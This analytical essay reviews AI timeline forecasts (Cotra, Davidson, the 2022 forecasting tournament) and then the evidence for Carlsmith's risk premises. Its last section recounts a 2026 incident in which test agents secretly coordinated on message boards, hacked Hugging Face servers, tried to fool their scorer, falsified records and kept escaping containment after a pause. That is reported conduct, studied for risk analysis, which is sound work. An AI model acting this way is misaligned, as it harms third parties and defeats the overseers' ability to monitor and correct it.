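Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress are a bigger problem for his argument. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach her 1,000-fold limit for the medium-horizon anchor in a little over six years. Growth in physical computation would have to cover the other seven orders of magnitude, which would take about 16 years at the 2.8-fold yearly growth implied by Alexander's figures. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress but keeping the limit shortens the crossing from 18 years to 16. Shortening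 it to 11 also requires dropping the limit, which is an assumption separate from the rate.

Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But with those numbers alone, the model gives late 2034, and Crox got an earlier date only by adding his guess about current automation.

Other changes to the models move the date by similar amounts. The estimates below come from different versions, so they don't add up.

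| Change | Years earlier |
|---|---|
| Let AI help with research and economic growth | About 6 |
| Let AI think for longer instead of training a larger model | About 5 |
| Use Epoch AI's growth rates | 5 to 6 |
| Assume that 2024 systems could automate 2.5 percent of AI research | About 8 |
| Lower Davidson's median requirement from 1e36 to 1e31 FLOP | About 10 |

Someone who already believes in a date near 2030 could call almost any of these the original mistake, but the date can't show which one was wrong, since it is only what many people now expect. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter mainly blames the missing help from AI. Alexander dismisses that explanation because such help had barely begun. Algorithmic progress is a better candidate than most because researchers have measured it separately, and nearly all their estimates are above Cotra's.

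Davidson could have corrected Cotra's halving time in 2023. His summary of the model cites halving times of 16 and 10 months for image classifiers and adds that language models had probably improved faster. He still kept a halving time of 2.5 years, in line with Cotra, and called it conservative. He calculated that a more aggressive assumption would bring the date forward by two to five years, much less than the two decades Alexander wants to explain.

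Alexander thinks that using probability distributions instead of the fixed values Hobbhahn criticised might have revealed algorithmic progress as a crucial input and given more weight to very early dates. Davidson's 10,000 runs did vary their inputs, and they gave full automation a 10 percent chance by 2029 or 2030. *Biological Anchors* gives 2031 as the 10 percent date in Cotra's forecast. Davidson's date is only one or two years earlier, even though he had also added help from AI. Hobbhahn's objection is still sound, but replacing a fixed value with a distribution solves only part of the problem if the distribution is centred on the wrong value.

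Users of these models have a lot of freedom in choosing the inputs. Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet when it came out, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. When Davidson released his model, Kokotajlo ran it with a requirement of 3e29 FLOP, a narrower gap between partial and full automation, and twice the return on software research. In that run, runaway growth began in mid-2028. Crox later got the same year by combining a requirement almost 700 times higher with faster growth, so two people can agree on a date even if they disagree about nearly all the inputs.

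A critic in the discussion, apparently Yudkowsky, asked why anyone should use the model if it can give 2030 as easily as 2050. He said forecasters might as well admit that they start with an intuition and look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. If his memory is accurate, he deserves credit for choosing his inputs before the measurements came in. The critic's complaint applies more strongly to anyone who adjusts the inputs now.

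### Objections to the method

Yudkowsky's main objection was that we can't infer how much computation an AI needs from how much the brain uses, because the two work differently. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. If deep learning would not succeed until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find something better first. In either case, he expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did.

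Alexander thinks this last argument is basically right, although progress has come from deep learning, not from a replacement for it. He is more generous to Cotra on the anchors, arguing that the extreme ones cancel out and that keeping only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He also says the choice of horizon matters little across so many orders of magnitude, but that depends on the growth rate. The medians of Cotra's short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which takes about 7 years to cover at the measured rate but almost 13 at 3.6-fold a year.

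A critic of Alexander's retrospective replied that errors cancelling out is no defence. The critic gave the example of an economist whose growth forecast assigns a 10 percent chance to the second coming and another 10 percent to aliens sharing their technology. The average might look sensible, but nobody should trust the remaining 80 percent. The critic thought the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by nematodes, was a similar reason to distrust Cotra's report.

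The same critic explained when rough estimates do work. If you multiply five guesses and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of four to five. The critic's own attempt to count American car dealerships this way was off by about a factor of ten. The critic still trusts such estimates for comparing charities, such as those that hand out malaria nets or treat worms, because no step requires reasoning about something wholly unfamiliar. The method fails if one factor has no connection to the answer. Averaging several such estimates helps only if the person making them understands the subject.

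The critic is right that a sensible average proves little, but the nematodes are a poor example. Cotra used evolution as a near-upper bound, and her middle anchors don't depend on that calculation. An error in her comparison between the brain and the algorithms of 2020 would affect all of the middle anchors, so it would not cancel out in the average.

A defender of the method in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* also found that comparison worrying. It requires human designs to trail nature's by about the same margin in very different fields, and the defender thought the written support for this was small and fragile. More examples and clear rules for choosing what to compare would help. But the defender still considered the method better than asking people how close AI feels. Another participant replied that a weak argument should hardly change anyone's view, because people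 can find weak arguments for any date.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained instead that Cotra's elaborate-looking model mostly restated the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, as it has under Moore's law. If that continues for long enough, any computing requirement becomes affordable. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails.

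Cotra's growth rates suggest that nostalgebraist was right about her later dates. After 2025, falling compute prices provide about a third of her growth in effective compute. Once spending reaches its cap and algorithms reach their limits, falling prices provide nearly all of it. But at the rates Epoch AI has measured, falling prices account for only 13 to 20 percent of growth, and the rest comes from bigger budgets and better algorithms. Alexander credits nostalgebraist with a related point, that a model with many inputs can depend on one or two that its author hardly researched. Algorithmic progress was one of his examples.

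### Were reasoning models the paradigm shift?

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. The extra computation is called inference-time or test-time compute because it happens when someone uses the model, not during training. In 2026 people disagreed about whether inference-time compute was the kind of shift Yudkowsky had expected.

Alexander sees a bend in METR's time horizons around 2024, but considers it too small to explain an error measured in orders of magnitude. The critic who objected to the anchors disagrees. Earlier GPT models each took about 100 times as much computation to train as the one before, but GPT-5 probably took no more than ten times as much as GPT-4. If GPT-5 was still a large advance, it must have come from something other than the bigger training runs that Cotra's model depends on.

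The critic got the estimate for GPT-5 from a chatbot, which cited Epoch AI. Even if the estimate is correct, one model from one company doesn't show that training runs stopped growing. Grok 4's training run used roughly 17 times as much computation as GPT-4's.

A commenter who defended Cotra accepted that letting models think at length had given the field about two years of progress almost for free. But the commenter argued that this soon costs more than hiring people, so companies can't keep scaling it up as they did training. The trial-and-error training behind reasoning models is also far less efficient than ordinary training, and its benefits have carried over less to tasks it doesn't cover.

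Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy report supports Alexander's position. It cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimated that such methods could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. A compute-based model could therefore include inference-time reasoning more than a year before o1, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted a development that wouldn't fit such a model. A thirtyfold gain in effective compute equals about 17 months of growth at the measured rate, which is close to the commenter's two years.

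Yudkowsky still deserves some credit for saying that people would find ways around the costs assumed in Cotra's 2020 model, which left this route out.

### What later models kept

Later forecasters still modeled effective compute as growing until it meets a requirement, and most added AI's help with research to their models. They gradually stopped using biology to set the requirement.

| Model | Source of the requirement | AI speeds up research? | Full automation or nearest equivalent |
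|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Biological anchors | No | About 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Cotra's anchors, raised tenfold | Yes | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Kokotajlo's inputs, 2023 | Kokotajlo's judgement | Yes | 2028 |
| Crox, 2025 | Guess at what AI could already automate | Yes | Late 2028; overall mean of 2030 |

Kokotajlo regards his later work, including the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, as building on Cotra's. That work forecasts available computation much as hers did, but he replaced her anchors with his own estimate of how much AI would need. Another participant in the discussion found it odd to credit Cotra for this. The critic of Alexander's retrospective was also unsure how much she had contributed, because the hard part was estimating how much computation AI would need and, in the critic's view, she got that seriously wrong. That verdict is premature because nobody has measured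 this requirement, but none of the later forecasts of dates near 2030 depends on her estimates of it.

Replacing the anchors with current automation makes a model easier to check, because people can observe the starting point. It is still hard to say what share of a researcher's tasks AI can do, especially when the tasks change as AI takes some over. Crox suggested modelling how much AI speeds up research instead, which METR has since tried to estimate at Anthropic.

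## How other forecasters did on the same questions

Cotra's forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2025 was about 2.5 times too high, judging by the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. In 2022, with two more years of data, a group of forecasters known for their accuracy answered nearly the same question for 2024. Their median was about eleven times too low by the same estimate.

### The 2022 tournament

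The forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. The 172 questions ranged from the price of hydrogen to human extinction.

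The tournament had four stages. Participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing and summarised their reasons. Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the organisers rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For quantities such as costs, each participant gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

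Three of the questions correspond roughly to inputs in Cotra's model. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered them, and Hadshar pooled the experts from all fields because so few AI specialists answered.

### The cost of the largest training run

| End of year | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters' median, 2022 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | $35 million | – |
| 2025 | $1 billion | – | $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
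| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $100 million | – |
| 2050 | About $550 billion | $300 million | – |

Cotra's figures for 2030 and 2050 follow from her assumptions about how fast spending grows and where it stops. The superforecasters' figures for those years come from a commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Their 2050 figure agrees with Hadshar's calculation that the superforecasters' medians double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, which would take them from $35 million to $299 million.

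GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so OpenAI probably did much of the training in 2024. Even if we divide its cost by 2.6 to remove a full year of growth at the measured rate, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was more than four times too low. GPT-4.5 also cost more than they expected the largest run of 2050 to cost. Their forecast for 2024 was probably already wrong when they made it, because GPT-4's run in 2022 had cost an estimated $50 million, though outsiders didn't know that yet.

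The experts' median forecast for 2024 was $60 million, which was closer but still far too low. Their initial forecasts were much higher, and the discussion led them to lower these, which made them less accurate on this question.

The teams' written reasons show how they went wrong. Many multiplied current costs by a modest factor. They thought costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, companies such as Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and language models would soon run short of text. They also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset any growth in model size. One forecaster suggested that "maybe the recent spending spree was just researchers showing off". Others followed Cotra and expected spending to rise quickly towards the limits of company budgets, but they were too few to move the median.

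One of the arguments for forecasting low costs was good. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months, and Cotra's $1 billion was consistent with that trend. A team in the tournament calculated that the trend implied a run costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. The superforecasters were right that the trend had broken, but they forecast growth of less than 9 percent a year when costs were still roughly tripling every year.

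They also did worse than Cotra on the price of computation. They expected a dollar to buy at most 7e17 FLOP in 2024, a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates for the best chip of 2023. Some teams had used outdated prices, so they unknowingly predicted that future chips would cost more than existing ones. Their medians imply that the price halves every 4.1 years. Cotra assumed 2.5 years, which is close to the measured trend.

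The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithmic progress. They forecast a halving time of 1.6 years, while Cotra estimated 2 to 3.5 years. Ho and colleagues later measured eight months for language models. The tournament asked only about image classifiers, so the superforecasters could extend the published trend without the adjustment Cotra made for a harder task.

### What their answers implied about dates

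Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model and left her anchors unchanged. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. With the fastest growth the superforecasters considered plausible, the median was still about 2065. Slower growth in spending accounted for more of the delay than any other input, and spending is also the input the superforecasters have since been most clearly wrong about.

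Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model released in 2023, gives a similar result. It resembles Cotra's model but estimates the required computation from how language models improve with scale instead of from biology. Its median was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs. Hadshar found that the median moved to 2052 with the experts' inputs and to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs.

The superforecasters thought transformative AI was much less likely than either model implied. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75 percent, while Cotra's model gives about 35 percent when run with their own inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 percent, a lower threshold than the 20 to 30 percent Cotra had in mind.

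Their answers depended heavily on the wording, however:

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2030 | 1% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2050 | 20.5% |
| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or changes the world as profoundly | 2070 | 13% |
| World growth above 15 percent in some year | 2070 | 3.75% |
| World growth above 15 percent in some year | 2100 | 3% |

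The first two rows come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which points out that nobody had tested superforecasters over periods this long. The last two rows contradict each other, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts' answers were even less consistent, at 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100. It is hard to give the exact numbers much weight, but they do show that the superforecasters considered explosive growth very unlikely. The growth figures so far are consistent with that view.

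### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four were about tests on which AI systems improved faster than most participants had expected.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
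| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI experts gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

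2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The results would then favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four results largely have the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The real ratio could be as low as 3 or 4 to 1.

The experts may also have done better on AI simply because they expect new technology to advance quickly. In the same tournament, the climate experts overestimated progress in their own field by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

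Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individually, though, they did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

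They would also have forecast training costs well by extrapolating the trend. Extending the trend up to 2022 gives only a little more than twice the estimated cost of training GPT-4.5.

### The olympiad and the 1 percent claim

Yudkowsky has used the olympiad forecast against Open Philanthropy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* he wrote that a funder could hire supposed superforecasters and get back a 1 percent probability that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Another participant asked for a source, saying that in the tournament report the superforecasters' 5th percentile date for the event was 2025, so they must have given it at least 5 percent.

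Neither figure matches the 2.3 percent the Forecasting Research Institute later published. The 5th percentile may be compatible with it, since someone who gives 5 percent by the end of 2025 would give less for the period before July. Yudkowsky's 1 percent is too low. It matches the superforecasters' probability that Bostrom will affirm AGI by 2030, so Yudkowsky may have confused the two questions.

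Correcting his mistake does little to improve the superforecasters' record, because 2.3 percent was also a very bad forecast. The table uses the logarithmic score, where lower is better, to compare it with the probabilities given by Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The questions may have been worded slightly differently, and the forecasters did not all answer at the same time.

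| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 3.8 |
| Christiano | 8% | 2.5 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 2.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 1.8 |

Yudkowsky did best. He gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did and seven times the probability that the superforecasters did, though he still thought it unlikely. The participant who challenged Yudkowsky's claim took Christiano's 8 percent as the best available guess at Open Philanthropy's own view, which would put Open Philanthropy much closer, by ratio, to Yudkowsky than to the superforecasters.

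### Did forecasters say what the funder wanted?

Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters had sensed which answers Open Philanthropy wanted. The other participant replied that Cotra had publicly predicted a $1 billion training run, so forecasters trying to please her employer would have named a figure far above $35 million. The participant thought the simpler explanation was that nearly everyone had underestimated the AI progress of the 2020s.

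Yudkowsky answered that an institution can reward a particular kind of disagreement. He cited Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, which offered prizes for essays that challenged its views on AI. He said that all the money went to arguments for later timelines and lower risk, and that this was predictable.

Even if he is right about the prizes, they are weak evidence about the tournament, because judges can choose only among the essays they receive. The winning arguments, as he describes them, also didn't persuade Cotra or Karnofsky, who both moved to earlier dates. The other participant had the impression that Open Philanthropy ran the contest only because the cryptocurrency company FTX had started it and then collapsed, and that the staff weren't excited about the entries. This participant added that a cynic could just as easily claim the opposite, that a funder wants outside forecasters to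 hold more extreme views so that its own look moderate.

An earlier set of forecasts also suggests an honest mistake. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, had commissioned predictions of AI benchmark scores, and these were also far too low. In a reply in the same discussion that is evidently his, Steinhardt says that Open Philanthropy paid for the work and that the forecasters came from a company called Hypermind. He says that in retrospect they didn't seem especially good at AI questions, or else weren't trying hard enough. But he had also consulted some very good forecasters who specialised in AI, and progress surprised them too.

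Steinhardt thought almost everyone had underestimated progress on MATH. The better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise and were mostly well calibrated afterwards. The tournament's superforecasters seem to have adjusted too little. Cotra was citing surprising benchmark results by August 2022, and the superforecasters could revise their forecasts until the end of October, but they gave the MATH result only a 9.3 percent chance.

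Yudkowsky conceded that he should give somewhat more weight to the view that the superforecasters had delivered "an honest terrible report". He suggested that they had confused the useful rule that dramatic things seldom happen with the claim that AGI will never happen. That fits their reasoning about training costs, where they treated a few years of apparently flat spending as the norm.

### Forecasts of risk

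The tournament also included questions about catastrophe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading the other side, hardly changed either group's view.

Nobody has tested these risk estimates or Carlsmith's, and if a catastrophe does happen, probably nobody will be left to score them. The absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about which estimates are right. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5 percent chance by 2070 and another gives it 10 percent, and both spread the risk evenly over the years from 2021. By late 2026, someone who began with equal trust in the two should put about 50.1 percent on the first being right.

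The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but so far it hasn't.

That test mixed questions about AI with others about nuclear weapons, hydrogen and carbon capture, so it could easily miss a link that exists only within AI. The AI specialists were more worried than the superforecasters and less surprised by the benchmark results. This is some reason to trust them more about how soon powerful AI will arrive. It is a much weaker reason to trust them more about whether people will be able to control it, since a forecaster can predict mathematics scores well without knowing anything about controlling AI. The next group of tournament questions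 comes due in 2030 and includes questions about Bostrom's view of AGI and the share of people in work.

### More recent forecasts

Cotra has since done well against other forecasters over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025, and Cotra came third. The respondents, recruited mainly through a newsletter about AI and posts on X, tended to expect powerful AI fairly soon and to rate the risk of catastrophe highly, so she was competing with people who already followed AI closely. But a forecaster can rank high and still get the numbers wrong, as she soon found with her January 2026 forecasts.

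Kokotajlo says that *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the coming years that he published in 2021, held up pretty well, and that its success inspired *AI 2027*. One of his colleagues describes 2027 as a plausible date for AGI and roughly the most likely single year, but not a confident prediction.

Some forecasters have predicted earlier dates than Cotra's, and those predictions will soon be testable. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* points out that Anthropic officially expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, which is now only a few months away. The commenter thought such forecasts would prove much too early and that Cotra deserved some credit for resisting them.

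Experts outside the AI companies have generally been more cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), another FRI project, found that most of its members expected much slower progress than company leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence. The median expert still expected large changes, and gave a 60 percent chance that AI will solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so someone who knew which expert to believe would still face a wide range of outcomes.

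## Evidence since 2021 on the premises of the risk report

Nobody can score Carlsmith's risk estimate yet, but several of his six premises are about what AI systems can do and how they behave, which researchers can now check against real systems. The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that work towards a goal by taking a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. The agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

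### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack and reached private databases and code. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents ran programs on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and gained administrator access to several clusters of machines.

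According to the investigators, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the answer and fail them for cheating. A short summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) lists other reasons for the attack, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining credentials and infrastructure that the agents could share. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, had said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune added that, according to OpenAI, the models had no malicious intent.

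OpenAI had never set up the check the agents feared. They could have had full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

### Feasibility and incentives

Carlsmith's first premise requires systems that plan, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some task that confers power. In 2021 he wasn't sure whether systems like GPT-3 or AlphaStar planned at all. The July agents clearly planned. They split their work into projects, assigned jobs to one another, and set deadlines and rules for vetoing risky steps. One agent passed its notes to a new agent with a larger budget, and the new agent then sent out hundreds of assignments.

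They also understood a good deal about their situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, examines whether a system knows that it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use. The July agents knew they were taking a test and had read how it worked. They also understood what they could do with stolen credentials and control of a server. But they were wrong about whether the check existed, which mattered most to their plans.

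The third property is the least certain. Hacking is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer power, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the attack as "nation-state level". But hundreds of agents working in parallel broke into one company, which doesn't show that they were better than the best human hackers. Models still show poor judgement on tasks that a computer can't check. The first premise is not yet clearly true. But with 44 years left before Carlsmith's deadline, his 65 percent estimate looks too low.

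His main doubt about incentives was that collections of specialised tools might do the same work without any system that plans. He wrote that he would find this a substantial comfort. Developers have instead put a lot of effort into agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in the July experiments, and many ran for days. Redwood Research notes that training AI systems to coordinate is useful because developers want them to work together productively, but that it can have dangerous side effects.

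The investigation itself shows how strong the incentive can be. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free computing credit to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, analyse the transcripts. They found that its work was often unreliable, but people could not have read so much text in the time available. Carlsmith had expected this kind of pressure. He imagined scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people, which could design a vaccine in a pandemic but might seize power if they had the chance. He thought some people would use them anyway.

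This evidence does not show how much demand there will be across the wider economy for agents that run without supervision. Anthropic's researchers were still using AI mostly as an assistant in October. But the premise requires only strong incentives to build such systems, and those incentives are now easy to see.

### The difficulty of alignment

The third premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive enough to deploy. The July agents understood what OpenAI wanted. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and in their reasoning they described the attack as outside their task and unethical. Yet more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that were already active on the message board joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* reports that at least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious.

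About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators understood that OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. These copies matter more for the third premise, because OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 Sol attractive enough to deploy.

But OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block Sol from hacking, and the investigators thought those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Under Carlsmith's premise, developers can rely on such restrictions. So the incident is good evidence that current training leaves flawed objectives in place, which Carlsmith already expected, but weaker evidence that developers can't deploy such models safely.

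The test conditions were also unusual. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which gives agents assigned those tasks more reason to cheat. An OpenAI researcher reportedly noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers. OpenAI can fix the tasks and change the training.

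But Carlsmith warned that such fixes may correct the behaviour without changing the objective. If a developer penalises a model for lying, the model may learn to avoid only the lies that people detect. Some of the July behaviour resembles this. Many agents looked for ways to disguise their cheating instead of stopping, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of what the agent had done. All the falsifications the investigators saw were small tests.

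The evidence for the most worrying kind of deception is thin. Carlsmith was concerned about systems that behave well in testing because they want people to deploy them. Greenblatt reports that the July agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tried to fool the scorer, and they made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, where the investigators later read their plans. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, points out that the same techniques would also alter records that people read. The agents therefore had some of the skills needed to deceive people.

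Developers themselves rate the risk as low for now. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But such a rating depends on what models can do as well as what they aim for, so it is weak evidence about whether much more capable models will be easy to align. Overall, the third premise looks somewhat more likely than it did in 2021.

### Does cheating on a test count as seeking power?

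Carlsmith defined misaligned power-seeking as active efforts to gain and keep power in ways the designers didn't intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. In his example, an AI that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends power to only one of two towns is causing harm but not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying that town.

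By that definition, breaking into a company to get a better test score is power-seeking, though wanting the better score is not. Much of what happened matches Carlsmith's list of examples.

| Carlsmith's example | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Breaking out of a contained environment | Agents reached the open internet |
| Hacking | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Getting additional computing resources | Agents ran programs on other organisations' machines |
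| Coordinating illicitly with other AI systems | About 1,200 agents shared a message board |
| Resisting attempts to monitor them | Agents falsified some records, mainly to fool the scorer |
| Resisting attempts to shut them off | Some agents that lost access to Hugging Face waited, or told the others |

A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, suggesting that the system might just have been trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful for that. This may well be right, but it is also how Carlsmith expected power-seeking to arise. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to seize blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding. OpenAI describes the July models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned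 tasks.

It is harder to tell whether agents would keep seeking power after it stopped helping with their task. The agent that had sent out hundreds of assignments hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to its test. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, which suggests a limited desire for power, but its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. But Cotra was surprised by how often agents worked to make the whole group more capable even when this didn't help with their own task. Some risked failing their task, or ended their run early, to get information for the others.

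Thorstad's objection to the general argument therefore still has some force. The incident shows that agents with one kind of goal will seize resources that help them reach it, but not that AI systems with very different goals would do the same or try to keep what they took.

### The trillion-dollar threshold

Carlsmith's fourth premise also requires deployed systems to cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total, in 2021 dollars. The July agents were in a test, although they harmed a real company outside it. The investigators did not estimate the cost, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how far the security breach went. If each such attack cost $1 billion, an arbitrary figure, a thousand of them would reach the threshold.

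A trillion dollars is less than 1 percent of the world's annual output, so widespread failures could cause that much damage quickly. If annual damage started at $100 million and grew tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion in four years. Nobody has measured such a trend, and one large incident can't establish one.

The small scale of the damage so far gives little reason to lower the probability of the fourth premise, because Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and his doubt about the premise rested on how people would respond to them. The incident makes harmful power-seeking more plausible because it involved real models and a real victim, but it doesn't show whether people will stop such behavior before it causes far more expensive damage.

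### Whether people can correct the failures

Carlsmith used the term "warning shots" for early cases of power-seeking by systems still weak enough for people to stop. He thought such cases should make everyone very worried, and that it was better if they came early. OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The dates come from the investigators' report, Greenblatt's summary and 80,000 Hours.

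| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training are already using unauthorised message boards |
| June 26 | An agent gains administrator access to an internal OpenAI system |
| July 4 to 6 | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI investigates, pauses some evaluations and wipes the message board |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its experiments |
| July 8 | Agents set up new message boards |
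| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face |
| July 12 | Most of the agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| July 19 | Other agents' intrusion into an OpenAI computing cluster sets off OpenAI's alarm |

The pause in early July failed. OpenAI removed the messages and worked on the vulnerability it had found, but agents were communicating again less than a day after the first new run began. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI's alarm went off six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out, and only because a different group of agents found keys that the attackers left behind.

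Still, people regained control when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents about two days after the first break-in. By then, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Some readers of Cotra's post thought better precautions would have been simple, and one asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no internet connection. If such measures are enough, the problem is easy to correct. Redwood Research expects that in the near term companies will mostly succeed in preventing lasting unauthorised coordination between agents, and says the risk of a takeover depends heavily on whether they do.

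Outside investigation is another form of correction. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, read the agents' unedited reasoning and corrected the public account of the motive. But OpenAI limited them to seven questions and could remove non-public information from their report. They were not allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix the problem, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again and that this concern affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. The LessWrong commenter blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted a neutral body with the access and independence that American plane-crash investigators have.

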